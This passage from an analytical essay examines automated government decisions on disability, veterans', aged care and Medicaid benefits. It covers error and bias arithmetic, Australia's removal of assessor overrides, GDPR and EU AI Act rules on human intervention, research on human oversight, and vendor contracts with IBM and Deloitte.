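Noise is also easier to notice than bias. The spread in the 2011 study's figures revealed a problem even though no one knew which claimants were really disabled. A uniform error produces no spread, so only a comparison with a reliable outside standard will reveal it. The thermometer comparison is weak here because an inspector can check a thermometer against a better one, whereas the available standard for disability is usually the judgment of other officials. An algorithm trained on their past decisions will average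 out their random errors but keep any bias they share, and having the same officials re-rate a sample of cases would not expose that bias.

Supporters reply that none of this favours officials, who can share a bias and be inconsistent as well. That is true, but the benefit of consistency then depends on someone looking for the bias and correcting it, and the agencies in Michigan and Australia went years without doing so.

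### Unusual cases

A single figure for bias can also hide who bears it. Suppose the algorithm rates 95% of claimants 4 points too low, and the other 5%, who have rare combinations of conditions, 40 points too low. The average error is 5.8, almost the same as before. But the total error is now

0.95 × 4² + 0.05 × 40² = 95.2

which is barely better than the officials' 100, and the unusual cases account for 80 points of it. If officials handled those cases by hand, with their usual total error of 100, the figure would fall to about 20. Here the combination beats either method alone, provided that the officials can tell which cases are unusual. If they replaced the software's result in ordinary cases too, the total would climb back towards 100.

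This example makes the old complaint that software removes discretion more precise. Calo and Citron counted discretion among the reasons for having agencies, and the example suggests that an agency can preserve most of the value of discretion by keeping it for a small share of cases.

Coglianese accepts that software could make decisions more accurate and less biased, but thinks that people who depend on the government also need someone to listen to them, and that *Mathews* gives this almost no weight. He suggests a right to human empathy rather than a right to a human decision, because human decisions are not always empathic and a right to them would preserve officials' errors. Courts would ask whether a decision is important enough that the agency must offer the person contact and help. Automation could free staff for this work, though agencies might cut the staff instead.

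### Two tools at Social Security

Judges still decide Social Security disability claims, but the agency's appeals office built software called Insight that checks draft decisions for roughly 30 kinds of quality problem. For instance, it can flag a draft that says a claimant can stand for only two hours a day but cites a job that requires standing all day. The judge or staff attorney then decides what to do about the problem.

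According to Glaze and colleagues, before the office used AI, its staff mapped about 2,000 possible types of decision into a decision tree and recorded why the Appeals Council and the courts sent cases back. The staff found that nearly all errors were inadvertent and often came from shortcuts that usually gave an acceptable answer. After management turned down its requests for more staff, the office raised the productivity of the people it had and built its tools quietly, which the chapter calls "stealth innovation". The chapter is an insiders' account, since two of its authors, Kurt Glaze and Gerald Ray, worked in the office.

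Insight is well suited to catching inadvertent mistakes, but it is unlikely to do much to narrow the gap between a judge who grants 10% of claims and one who grants 90%, because both can write flawless drafts.

The Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT) comes earlier in the process and has more influence. State examiners must use it for their initial decisions. Its screens take them through the agency's five legal questions: whether the person is working, has a severe impairment, has an impairment on the agency's list, can do their old job, and can do any other work. It then uses the answers to produce the official explanation that judges and courts later read.

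Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, objects that if the screens leave out a permissible line of reasoning, it never reaches the record, and a court cannot ask why it is missing. His example is a software update that stopped examiners from inadvertently using one of the grid's rules to settle a claim. The agency made the update without amending its regulations. But that rule leads to denials for people who can still do heavy work, so the update probably protected some claimants from mistaken denials.

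Talbert's better example comes from immigration. Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed "release" from the options that its risk assessment software could recommend for people in detention, and one study estimated that this halved the number of releases. Individual officers could hardly have shifted the results so far in one direction unless someone had instructed them all. Talbert would require public comment for a software change when the tool is mandatory, limits lawful reasoning and feeds the official record. This test is narrower than Citron's, which could cover any miscoded rule.

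Social Security plans to use more AI. On its web page *Super intelligence at Social Security*, the agency calls AI "super intelligence" and says it has used AI for more than 20 years. A National Academy of Social Insurance (2025) report on AI in disability decisions recommended that the agency preserve human decision-making.

### Veterans' claims

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has automated more of its work, and its inspector general has examined both the staff and the software. *Errors in disability cases for 'painful scars' resulted in overpayment* (Military Times, 2026) reports that staff made errors in an estimated 38% of 47,300 decisions about painful scars. Most of the errors were technical, but an estimated 920 led to overpayments, about 2% of the decisions. The VA replied that the seven overpayments the inspectors found amounted to only 0.015% of all the decisions, but the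 inspectors found those seven in a sample of 130, a rate of 5.4%.

VA staff rate disability claims with software whose calculators and warnings they can override. They did so about 50,800 times in six months of 2024, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026). The office estimated that about 5,200 overrides were unwarranted and another 4,700 were warranted but poorly justified, so staff were right in about 90% of overrides. All 46 sampled overrides of the calculators and of one type of warning were warranted. This fits the example above, in which officials add most by correcting a minority of cases, though the review could not show how often staff accepted a wrong result. By 2020, the VA had also stopped having its quality teams review overrides, and so lost a source of information about where the software fails.

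Since 2020, one VA system has been able to grant monthly payments to the survivors of veterans without staff involvement. It reads death certificates and applications, applies preset rules, and grants a claim that meets them all. Claims it cannot grant go to a person, so it never refuses anyone. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined about 8,100 grants the system made in the year to August 2024. The evidence supported most of them, but at least 8,000 had a legal or procedural defect in the decision or the letter. At least 2% resulted in an improper payment, and the best estimate is closer to 5%, based on nine errors in a sample of 160.

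The most common defects came from the same few rules. Nearly all the decisions failed to list all the evidence, and at least 7,000 letters left out the findings in the survivor's favour. Those findings legally bind later officials, but a widow who does not know that the VA has accepted the cause of death may have to argue the point again. A VA analyst reported the incomplete evidence lists in April 2020, and the agency closed the report that month without changing anything.

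The VA says the decisions comply with the law, but it is changing the letters. It defended its shorter quality checklist for automated claims by saying the manual checklist is meant to catch "human variance", which automation does not have. In the formula's terms, the agency had noticed that s was zero and looked less closely for b. The shorter checklist covered whether the system had granted the right claims, but not whether the letters met the legal requirements.

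The evidence on disability claims is harder to interpret. Automated Decision Support, a tool introduced in December 2021, gathers a veteran's medical records, searches them for keywords and writes a summary. It also checks whether the file is complete and orders another examination if it isn't. An employee then decides the claim. If the tool sends a file forward without a necessary examination, the Department of Veterans Affairs breaches its legal duty to help veterans gather evidence.

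The VA counted more than 66,000 evidence-collection errors in fiscal 2021 and over 329,000 in fiscal 2026, according to KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims*, which reports an investigation by The Beam, an Arizona State University newsroom. The department denies that the tool causes errors and says that denials going to higher-level review quadrupled between 2020 and 2026. That explains most of the rise, since four times 66,000 is 264,000, but the share of reviewed decisions sent back for more work also rose, from about 23% to 35%.

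Other things could have pushed that share up, including a 2022 law that made many claims more complicated. The department has also lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025, according to a congresswoman quoted in FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. The published figures do not separate the tool's errors from those of staff. The tool covers only some medical conditions, so the department could compare how error rates have changed for those conditions and for the rest.

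In one 2025 case, an appeals judge found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and a veteran's service records. The VA had denied his asthma claim without an asthma examination. Fox News reported that an earlier inspector general's review had found wrong decisions in 27% of 60 automated high blood pressure claims. That rate is not comparable to the 38% for scars, because the two reviews covered different conditions and probably counted different errors.

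The department plans to use the tool on 90% of claims by the end of 2027. A VA official told Congress in July 2026 that trained employees decide every disability claim. Another official had said in April that accuracy was close to 94%, based on a sample of approvals and denials, against a target of 96%. The VA also expects generative AI to take on tasks such as "preliminary adjudication", according to *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026). Thomas, the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, warned that the VA may fail to detect the errors such systems make because they are so opaque. A language model can also give different answers to the same file, so it would not automatically have the consistency that Sunstein's argument depends on.

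## Australian aged care, European law and the right to a human decision

Australia has taken the argument for consistency further than the American disability agencies. Since November 1, 2025, an algorithm has decided how much home care the government will fund for each older person who applies, and the law forbids the assessor who interviewed that person to change the result. Since 2018, by contrast, people in the European Union have had a right to human intervention in some automated decisions. Scholars disagree about whether that right is worth having.

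### The Integrated Assessment Tool

Support at Home is an Australian programme that pays for nursing, cleaning and similar help so that older people can stay out of nursing homes. An assessor visits or phones the applicant, for up to three hours if the case is complex, and enters their answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). An algorithm then assigns the applicant one of eight funding levels, and a second algorithm sets their priority, which determines how long they wait.

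Papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe three steps in the software's funding calculation. The first covers what the person can do, the second how far existing help meets their needs, and the third "compounding factors" that make a case more complex than similar ones. The published rules set out the first two steps but not the regression equations behind the third.

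Assessors can also type notes, but the algorithm does not use them. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that officials told a Senate inquiry the notes help the assessor write a support plan afterwards. David Pocock, an independent senator, gave the example of a man in his electorate who had very poor sight but could get to the toilet because he knew his own house. The algorithm classed him as mobile and continent and put him on level 2, though he could not see which medicines he was taking. Pocock thought any experienced clinician would have chosen level 4. This is a politician's account of one case, but uniform rules do worst in unusual cases like this.

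The department defends the tool by pointing to the old system's inconsistency. Greg Pugh, the official in charge of home support, told the inquiry that people with similar needs had received vastly different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. About 20–25% of approvals had been for the highest of the old levels, but in some jurisdictions the share reached 60%. He also cited A$4 billion in unspent funds as a sign that assessors had given some people more than they needed.

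The regional gap is decent evidence of inconsistency, though weaker than the spread among disability judges in one office, because older people's needs may differ between regions. The unspent money is worse evidence, because a shortage of provider capacity could explain some of the earlier surplus. The government also underspent by A$1.4 billion in the first financial year of the new system, and the aged care minister, Sam Rae, blamed that on providers' limited capacity, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

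### How the override disappeared

Assessors could override the tool during its trials. In the run-up to the 2024–25 budget, the government decided to remove that power, but early guidance still promised them an override. The version of their manual released on the eve of the launch limited overrides to short-term programmes and nursing homes. In its talking points, the department told assessment organisations that the new rules were prescriptive, so an assessor who recommended ongoing home support had to accept the software's level. The department would monitor overrides and raise any improper ones with the organisations as part of managing their contracts, though it promised a "supportive and educational approach" at first.

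The testing did not support such a strict rule. The department collected 22,002 assessments in a 2023 trial, and the consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed whether the data were good enough to build a system that would work alongside human funding decisions. It advised running such a system for a period before letting it determine funding, and said that whether the software could replace the human decision maker was outside the scope of its review. It also found gaps in the data. Fewer than 3% of participants had taken the tests for incontinence and depression, probably because most did not meet the criteria for them, and assessors had rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial.

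The department later used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to adjust the algorithm. But Rintoul reports in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* that nobody outside the department had compared the final version's results with clinicians' judgments. The department's secretary, Blair Comley, replied that the department had validated the steps along the way and that clinicians work inside it. He also said it was hard to tell whether the final algorithm was, say, 97% the same as the one the department had tested.

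That comparison would have taken only 1,800 hours if two clinicians had each spent three hours assessing the same 300 people. It would have shown how often the software differed from clinicians and how often clinicians differed from each other. The department needed to know this to show that removing clinicians' discretion was an improvement.

Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* reports a further criticism that the tool combines 11 clinical tests whose errors can add up. If each test had an independent 5% chance of a misleading result, 43% of people who took all 11 would get at least one (1 − 0.95¹¹). Assessors use only the tests a case requires, and one misleading result need not change the assigned level, so this figure overstates the problem, but nobody can say by how much without a comparison.

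### Reviews and inquiries

A person who disagrees with a level has 28 days to ask the department for a review. In the whole of 2024–25, under the old system, 170 people did so. From November 2025 to early June 2026, 989 did, according to Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. The department's figures at two dates look like this:

| | Around late March 2026 | Early June 2026 |
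|---|---|---|
| Requests | about 800 | 989 |
| Finalised | 181 | 606 |
| Decision changed | 24 | 132 |
| Changed, as a share of finalised | 13% | 22% |

Neither percentage measures the tool's error rate. By June, 215 people had withdrawn their requests and the department had rejected 102 as having no legal standing. It had upheld 92 decisions, so of the decisions it either upheld or changed, it had changed 59%. (The outcomes Liao lists add up to 541, not 606.) Most people never asked for a review, and if assessments continued at the 2024–25 pace, fewer than 1% led to a request. A review may also fail to address the main complaint, because the rules that fix the levels presumably bind the reviewer too. If so, the reviewer can correct a wrong answer on the form but must accept the level that the right answers produce.

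The government has added several ways around the algorithm. On June 3, 2026, it announced a priority route for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly underestimated the urgency of their cases. Later that month it allowed assessors to correct mistakes in a finished assessment, according to HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026). Previously, even a data-entry error required a formal review, which could take 90 days. If the corrected assessment gives a different level, the assessor's manager chooses between the two, but can't choose a level the software didn't produce. In July the government announced that assessors could refer results they thought were wrong to the department.

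The Australian Human Rights Commission had argued in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) that public bodies must still explain and review their decisions when they introduce new technology. In a report on October 26, 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found that the department had run the assessment system unreasonably and that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent", according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. He also thought that the department might still not understand the legal framework it had created. The department had not checked that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications, as UA.News reports in *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. Anderson doubted that the referral route announced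 in July was enough.

The Ombudsman did not test the algorithm's clinical results, so his report does not establish how often it is wrong. According to SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026), the report includes complaints such as one from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease, whom the system told to wait ten to eleven months. The Ombudsman found that the trials and consultations the department relied on concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The department's claim that it tested the tool extensively and its critics' claim that it never tested the final algorithm can therefore both be true.

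Anderson recommended a law letting assessors substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The government instead expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also ordered an independent review of both algorithms, due in the first half of that year. According to HeadTopics, a Senate committee's interim report made 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to allow overrides.

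A bill from the opposition's health spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, would let assessors vary the result, require notices to explain how the tool was used, and give everyone assessed since the launch a right to reassessment. The petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, which is a campaigner's account, says the Senate has passed a bill restoring human control and the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives.

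### The missing general law

The Robodebt royal commission made two recommendations on automated decisions in 2023. The first was that Australia reform the law so that people can seek review and get explanations in plain language, and agencies publish their business rules and algorithms. The second was that a public body monitor and audit the decisions. The Ombudsman found that the aged care department had met neither recommendation.

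The department's own staff had considered the first one in October 2025, when an official wrote in an email that independent experts could examine the algorithm because "it is not a black box model". The department published information about the algorithm on October 6, 2026, but the Ombudsman was still not sure that outsiders could use it to reproduce a result. He said that without more openness, the tool was a "technological black box". Both descriptions are fair, because the algorithm is a regression equation, which is easy to examine but only for people who have it.

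Parliament has meanwhile authorised automation one scheme at a time. A law of August 2026 permits automated decisions in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for Australians with permanent and significant disabilities. A private member's bill of September 2026 addressed the general framework, but such bills rarely become law in Australia without the government's support.

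Aged care classification has the legal authority that Robodebt lacked, which makes its results harder to challenge. People who received a robodebt could argue, correctly, that averaging was unlawful. An aged care applicant can't make that argument if the assessor entered the answers correctly, because the rules define the lawful level as the one the criteria produce. The man with poor sight might need level 4 and still be legally entitled only to level 2.

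### What European law guarantees

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

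Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a government agency could try to avoid it by having an official sign whatever the software produces. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in the *SCHUFA* case in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the lender would be responsible for a score it could not explain, while SCHUFA, which could explain it, would have no duties to the woman under Article 22.

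In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of her credit score. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. This rule could have helped the Houston teachers, whose court did not need to examine SAS's equations and left them secret.

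Australia's tool would probably count as automated under *SCHUFA*, because the assessor confirms the answers but has no say in the level. That would not necessarily make it unlawful, since a law authorises it. The dispute would be over the safeguards, and a European court would have to decide whether review by an official who may be unable to depart from the algorithm's criteria amounts to human intervention. The court would have good reason to find that such a review does not.

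Both protections could change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The new text would also clarify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This proposal is separate from the recent changes to the AI Act. The UK, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, has already gone further. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally permits significant automated decisions unless they rely on sensitive data such as health records. People keep the right to be informed, to make representations, to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision. A decision counts as automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", a phrase that courts and the regulator will have to define.

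The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. Agencies that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

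The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. Amendments that took effect that July postponed them to December 2, 2027 for benefit systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter of the act, but it covers only systems the act classes as high-risk, so it probably has little practical effect before the postponed rules begin.

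The act also excludes software that only applies rules written by people, so it probably would not cover Robodebt or Michigan's MiDAS. A tool like Australia's, which applies written criteria and then regression equations, would be a borderline case. Article 22 has no such exclusion and covers automated processing of any kind.

### The case against a right to a human decision

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that a general right to a human decision is not justified. He considered four possible grounds for one. Software often predicts better than people do, so accuracy across the population does not support the right. People's interest in taking part and hearing reasons does not support it either, since many human decisions offer neither and an agency can add both to an automated process. A third ground is that machines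 judge people as members of groups, not as individuals, but officials also generalise from past cases. The fourth is that automated decisions might harm society more widely, and Huq thought narrower rules could deal with such harms.

He proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. A risk score is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the people given a 30% probability have the outcome. For a tool like the IAT, which assigns help rather than predicting outcomes, the equivalent would be that people assigned to each level need about that much care on average.

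This right would have been valuable in Australia, where nobody outside the department had checked the results, but it is hard for one person to use. The man with poor sight can't show that a tool is miscalibrated from his own case, because a calibrated tool still makes mistakes about individuals. He would need test results for hundreds of people, so Huq's right depends on somebody else having paid for an audit.

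A human override deals with a different problem. An assessor can see that the man cannot read his medicine labels, but the model has no input for that fact. Huq could answer that this argument for overrides is still about accuracy, and that it succeeds only if assessors who depart from the software are usually right to do so.

### Whether people catch the software's mistakes

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Some ban decisions made solely by software, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people are bad at the oversight all these policies depend on, and that requiring it helps agencies justify using faulty tools and lets them blame the official when something goes wrong.

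Considerable evidence supports the first part. In a 1999 flight simulation experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave some participants an automated aid that sometimes failed to announce an event. When it failed, they responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people who had no aid and had to watch the instruments. A 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues of studies of medical software found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. People can also misuse the power to override. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges overrode recommendations of lenient bail more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with a similar moderate risk.

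Other results are more encouraging. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, and found that people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, but this pattern did not appear among the civil servants, who were tested soon after the childcare benefits scandal. Allegheny County's hotline workers also disregarded many faulty scores. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to improve results where people outperformed the AI and worsen results where the AI was better.

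So a rule that a human must be involved is too crude. What matters is how many mistakes the official fixes and how many the official adds. Let q be the share of the software's results that are wrong, d the share of those that officials correct, and w the share of right results that they wrongly change. Overriding reduces errors when

q × d > (1 − q) × w

Suppose the software is wrong about 100 applicants in 1,000. If assessors correct 60 of these errors and wrongly change 40 of the 900 correct results, the errors fall from 100 to 80. If they wrongly change 90, the errors rise to 130. Overrides therefore help if more than half of them are right, assuming that all mistakes are equally serious. The American veterans' department passes this test easily, since its staff were right in about 90% of their overrides, but the Australian government cannot tell whether its assessors would pass.

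Green would therefore require an agency to show evidence in advance that a tool suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, and then to get public approval. I think this is right for a new tool, but it is less helpful to someone an existing tool has already put on the wrong level, who needs an official able to change it now.

### What makes an override real

Officials who can overrule software may rarely do so, as happened in Poland. From 2014 the country's job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society* (2019). Researchers attributed this to a lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the software was objective. Poland later abandoned the profiling.

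Time is the easiest condition to check. An official who has four minutes per case cannot reread a file, so an agency that promises human review should publish how long reviews take. Australian assessors are better placed than the Polish clerks because they have already spent up to three hours with the person being assessed.

Assessors also have information that the software lacks, which is the best reason to let them override it. But about 24% of IAT assessments took place over the phone, where an assessor is much less likely to notice that somebody cannot see, so an override would be more useful after a home visit. Assessors also need to know which facts led to the result. Otherwise they can tell that a level looks too low, but not whether the cause is a mistyped answer or the formula.

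Assessors in Australia have no authority over ongoing home support, meaning that their decisions about it don't take effect. A right to refer a case to the department only lets them request a different level of support. Unless the reviewer has the power to depart from the algorithm's criteria, the referral will lead to the same level after a delay.

Assessors are asked for a reason when they override the IAT's result, but not when they accept it. The department has also promised to monitor overrides through contracts. Together, these measures subtly penalise disagreement by making it safer for assessors and their employers to accept the result. Asking for reasons is sensible because they show where the software fails. But an agency could also ask for them in a random sample of accepted results, and judge staff on whether they were right instead of how often they disagreed.

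Before Parliament settles the argument, the department could let assessors in some regions record the level they would have chosen. Clinicians who do not know which level came from the software could then review a few hundred cases where the assessor and the software differ and a few hundred where they agree. The results would give the first estimates of q, d and w, without changing anybody's funding during the study.

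## Vendors and contracts in benefits and Medicare

In Australia, a law stopped assessors from overruling the aged care software. In the US, officials can lose control of a system less visibly, through a contract that lets a vendor design it and charge for later changes. *Public Procurement for Responsible AI* (2024) cites a 2023 statement by Senator Gary Peters that federal agencies had bought over half of their AI tools from commercial vendors, and reports that experts expect the share to be even higher in state and local government.

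### Buying a policy

When a county wants a risk score to choose which households to visit, somebody has to decide what the model should optimise, what counts as a wrongful payment, what type of model to use, which past cases to train it on, and what officials see on the screen. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue in *Procurement as Policy* that each of these choices sets policy. If the county's tender asks only for "a fraud detection system", the vendor makes all these choices and also sets the score threshold for a visit. If the contract also lets the vendor retrain the model, the policy can change later without anyone at the county deciding to change it.

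The law does little to stop this. The federal Administrative Procedure Act exempts contracts and agency management from notice and comment, and usually only a losing bidder can challenge a contract. Procurement rules protect values such as price and fair competition, so a county can follow all of them without discussing the threshold.

Mulligan and Bamberger's main example is COMPAS, software that Wisconsin courts used to estimate an offender's risk of committing another crime. The state said that the software compared each offender with others of the same gender. No court managed to find out how the software used gender, which could raise a constitutional problem at sentencing, and the two scholars found no sign that the state had ever deliberated about it. They also cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who asked 42 agencies in 23 states for records about six algorithmic programs.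 Only Allegheny County supplied both its algorithm and details of its development.

Mulligan and Bamberger would treat a design choice as policy if it limits the agency's later discretion or settles a question of values. The agency would then have to take expert advice, give reasons and let the public see the choice. They wanted agencies to share technical experts, on the model of two federal teams, 18F and the U.S. Digital Service. In 2025 the government closed 18F and turned the U.S. Digital Service into the Department of Government Efficiency.

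The argument is strongest for risk scores, where no statute sets the threshold, and weaker for rules engines like Colorado's, where the law was already mostly clear. A full rulemaking can also take a year or more, which is too long for every setting in a program. A faster version would have the agency publish the objective, the threshold and the expected error rates in the tender, before it signs a contract. That would not cover every purchase, since local governments also acquire AI in ways that may bypass the usual solicitation, as Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?* points out.

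### Indiana and IBM

In December 2006 Indiana gave IBM a ten-year contract worth about $1.3 billion to modernise how the state processed applications for food stamps, Medicaid and cash welfare. Call centres and scanned documents replaced local caseworkers. If a document went missing or an applicant missed an appointment, the state could refuse benefits for "failure to cooperate". Omega Young missed an appointment to renew her benefits because she was in hospital with cancer. She won her appeal the day after she died, according to *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece in The Contrarian. In *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012), the Indiana Supreme Court held that the state's notices violated due process because they did not adequately explain the refusals.

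Governor Mitch Daniels cancelled the contract in October 2009, and the state and IBM sued each other. A trial judge sided with IBM in 2012 and awarded it about $52 million. But in 2016 the Indiana Supreme Court judged IBM by the performance standards in the contract and found a material breach. After subtracting what the state owed IBM, mostly for equipment and the transfer of subcontracts, another judge awarded Indiana about $78 million.

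Measurable standards therefore helped the state recover money, though none of it compensated the people who had lost benefits. Such standards can also create bad incentives, because a contractor scored on how quickly it closes cases can improve its score by refusing people whose papers are incomplete.

### What the Tennessee court found

Tennessee hired the consultancy Deloitte in 2016 to build the Tennessee Eligibility Determination System (TEDS), a rules engine for the state's Medicaid program, TennCare. The state launched it in 2019, and people who had lost coverage sued in 2020. In August 2024, after a five-day trial, Judge Waverly Crenshaw ruled in *A.M.C. v. Smith* that TennCare had violated the Medicaid Act, the Due Process Clause and the Americans with Disabilities Act. The *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee, 2024) describes errors in the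 data, the notices and the appeals.

The data errors harmed disabled people most. Some people who used to receive Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal payment for disabled and older people with very little money, can keep Medicaid through special categories with more generous income rules. For several months TEDS did not consistently load the data identifying these people. Staff could have found it elsewhere but did not always look. Michael Hill qualified as an adult disabled since childhood, but the software put him in another category, counted too much of his income and started the process of ending his coverage. His sister appealed in May 2019, and TennCare put him in the right category eleven months later.

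TennCare also merged DiJuana Davis's family with another because both had the same case number in the old system. It sent her letters to the wrong address and, when she did not reply, cancelled coverage for her and her five children. The hospital called off her surgeries. Before she could rebook them, she became pregnant and developed a dangerous complication, according to KFF Health News' *Medicaid for Millions in America*. TennCare could not tell which other families it had placed in the wrong household, so it relied on them to appeal or reapply.

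Every notice stated that TennCare had looked at "different kinds of coverage", which the court found misleading. Until December 2022, notices ending coverage cited a 95-page collection of rules instead of the rule that applied. More than 179,000 people received such a notice. Kimberly Hagan, the TennCare official with the final say over the design of TEDS, admitted that federal law required a specific citation, and said that other changes to the system had been more urgent. The notices also didn't tell people that they could get their coverage back without a gap if they sent in missing papers within 90 days and showed that they were eligible.

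TennCare asked people who appealed to identify a factual mistake and could close the case without a hearing if they didn't. Carlissa Caudill, who has severe lung disease, received SSI and so qualified automatically. TennCare wrote to ask what mistake it had made, then closed her first appeal because she had not supplied the facts it wanted. She spent two months without coverage and avoided treatment. The policy was especially unfair because TennCare's notices were vague, so people had to find an error in a decision it had not explained.

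The plaintiffs did not win on everything; for example, they failed to prove that TennCare had no system for accommodating disabled people. But according to Tennessee Lookout's *Federal court*, the judge found that the agency "sat on its hands for months" before fixing errors it knew about. His ruling decided liability without ordering a remedy. In an order that September, Crenshaw (2024) confirmed that the ruling was not a final judgment and that the parties were to try mediation first.

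### What the contract allowed

Deloitte was not a defendant, but its contract helps explain why corrections took so long. KFF Health News' *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions* reports that Tennessee could at first pay up to $103.6 million for changes outside the contract's original scope, and that a 2023 amendment raised the limit to $417 million. The whole contract is now worth $1.12 billion over a decade, according to KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled*. Tennessee says it does not pay to fix vendor errors, and attributes the increase to modernisation and new federal rules during the pandemic.

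Deloitte says it fixes "defects" without charge, while the state pays for "change requests", and the two sides may disagree about which a problem is. Florida's system ended some new mothers' coverage after two months when they were entitled to twelve. A state employee testified that the system had reverted to the old rule. A Deloitte manager denied that this was a defect but said the company had fixed it for free. The manager also said a separate fault might have caused other mothers to lose coverage.

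Many contracts also cap the hours of work a state can order in a year. When Florida asked for clearer termination notices, Deloitte estimated the work would take 28,000 hours, more than twice the 12,600 the state sets aside each year for all revisions. It later offered a narrower version that would take 12,000. An agency under such a cap has to choose which problem to fix first, as Hagan did with the citations.

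Even so, the cost per person can be tiny. Kentucky paid $522,455 for a change request after a fault blocked a woman's application, and finished the first phase ten months after she lost coverage. If correcting Tennessee's citations had cost the same (an assumption, since the jobs were different), the cost would have been $2.92 for each person who received a defective notice. The federal government pays 75% of the cost of running these systems and 90% of the cost of developing them, so Tennessee would have paid less than a dollar per person, which makes C in the *Mathews* test very small.

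In its defence, Deloitte says that the states own the systems and make the policies, and that millions of people get benefits through them every day. TEDS improved on the software it replaced, which could not decide cases automatically, and it often approves applications overnight. But similar errors have appeared in several states. In 2025 Michigan's system failed to register that Marie Noon was disabled and refused her Medicaid. She paid for her medicines herself until the state reversed the decision months later. Michigan says it knows of no systemic problem.

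A Deloitte executive told KFF Health News that a change one state requests is probably not relevant to the others, because each system is custom-built. Yet Tennessee's system reused components from Georgia's, and Deloitte advertised its experience in 31 other states when it bid in Michigan. At least 25 states have such contracts with the company. A clause requiring a vendor to tell every client when it finds a fault in a shared component would cost little, and the federal government could make it a condition of funding.

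It could also insist that states be able to leave their vendors. Michigan's auditors found in 2010 that Deloitte had not passed on the knowledge the state needed to run its system alone, and the first contract grew from about $70 million to $124.1 million. The state says it could now manage without the company. Demand for this work is rising because the 2025 federal tax and spending law requires states to reprogram their systems for new Medicaid rules. Georgia's earlier program with a work requirement, for which Deloitte built the eligibility system, has cost $109 million, of which $34 million went to health benefits, according to WUSF (2025).

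### Could a vendor be a state actor?

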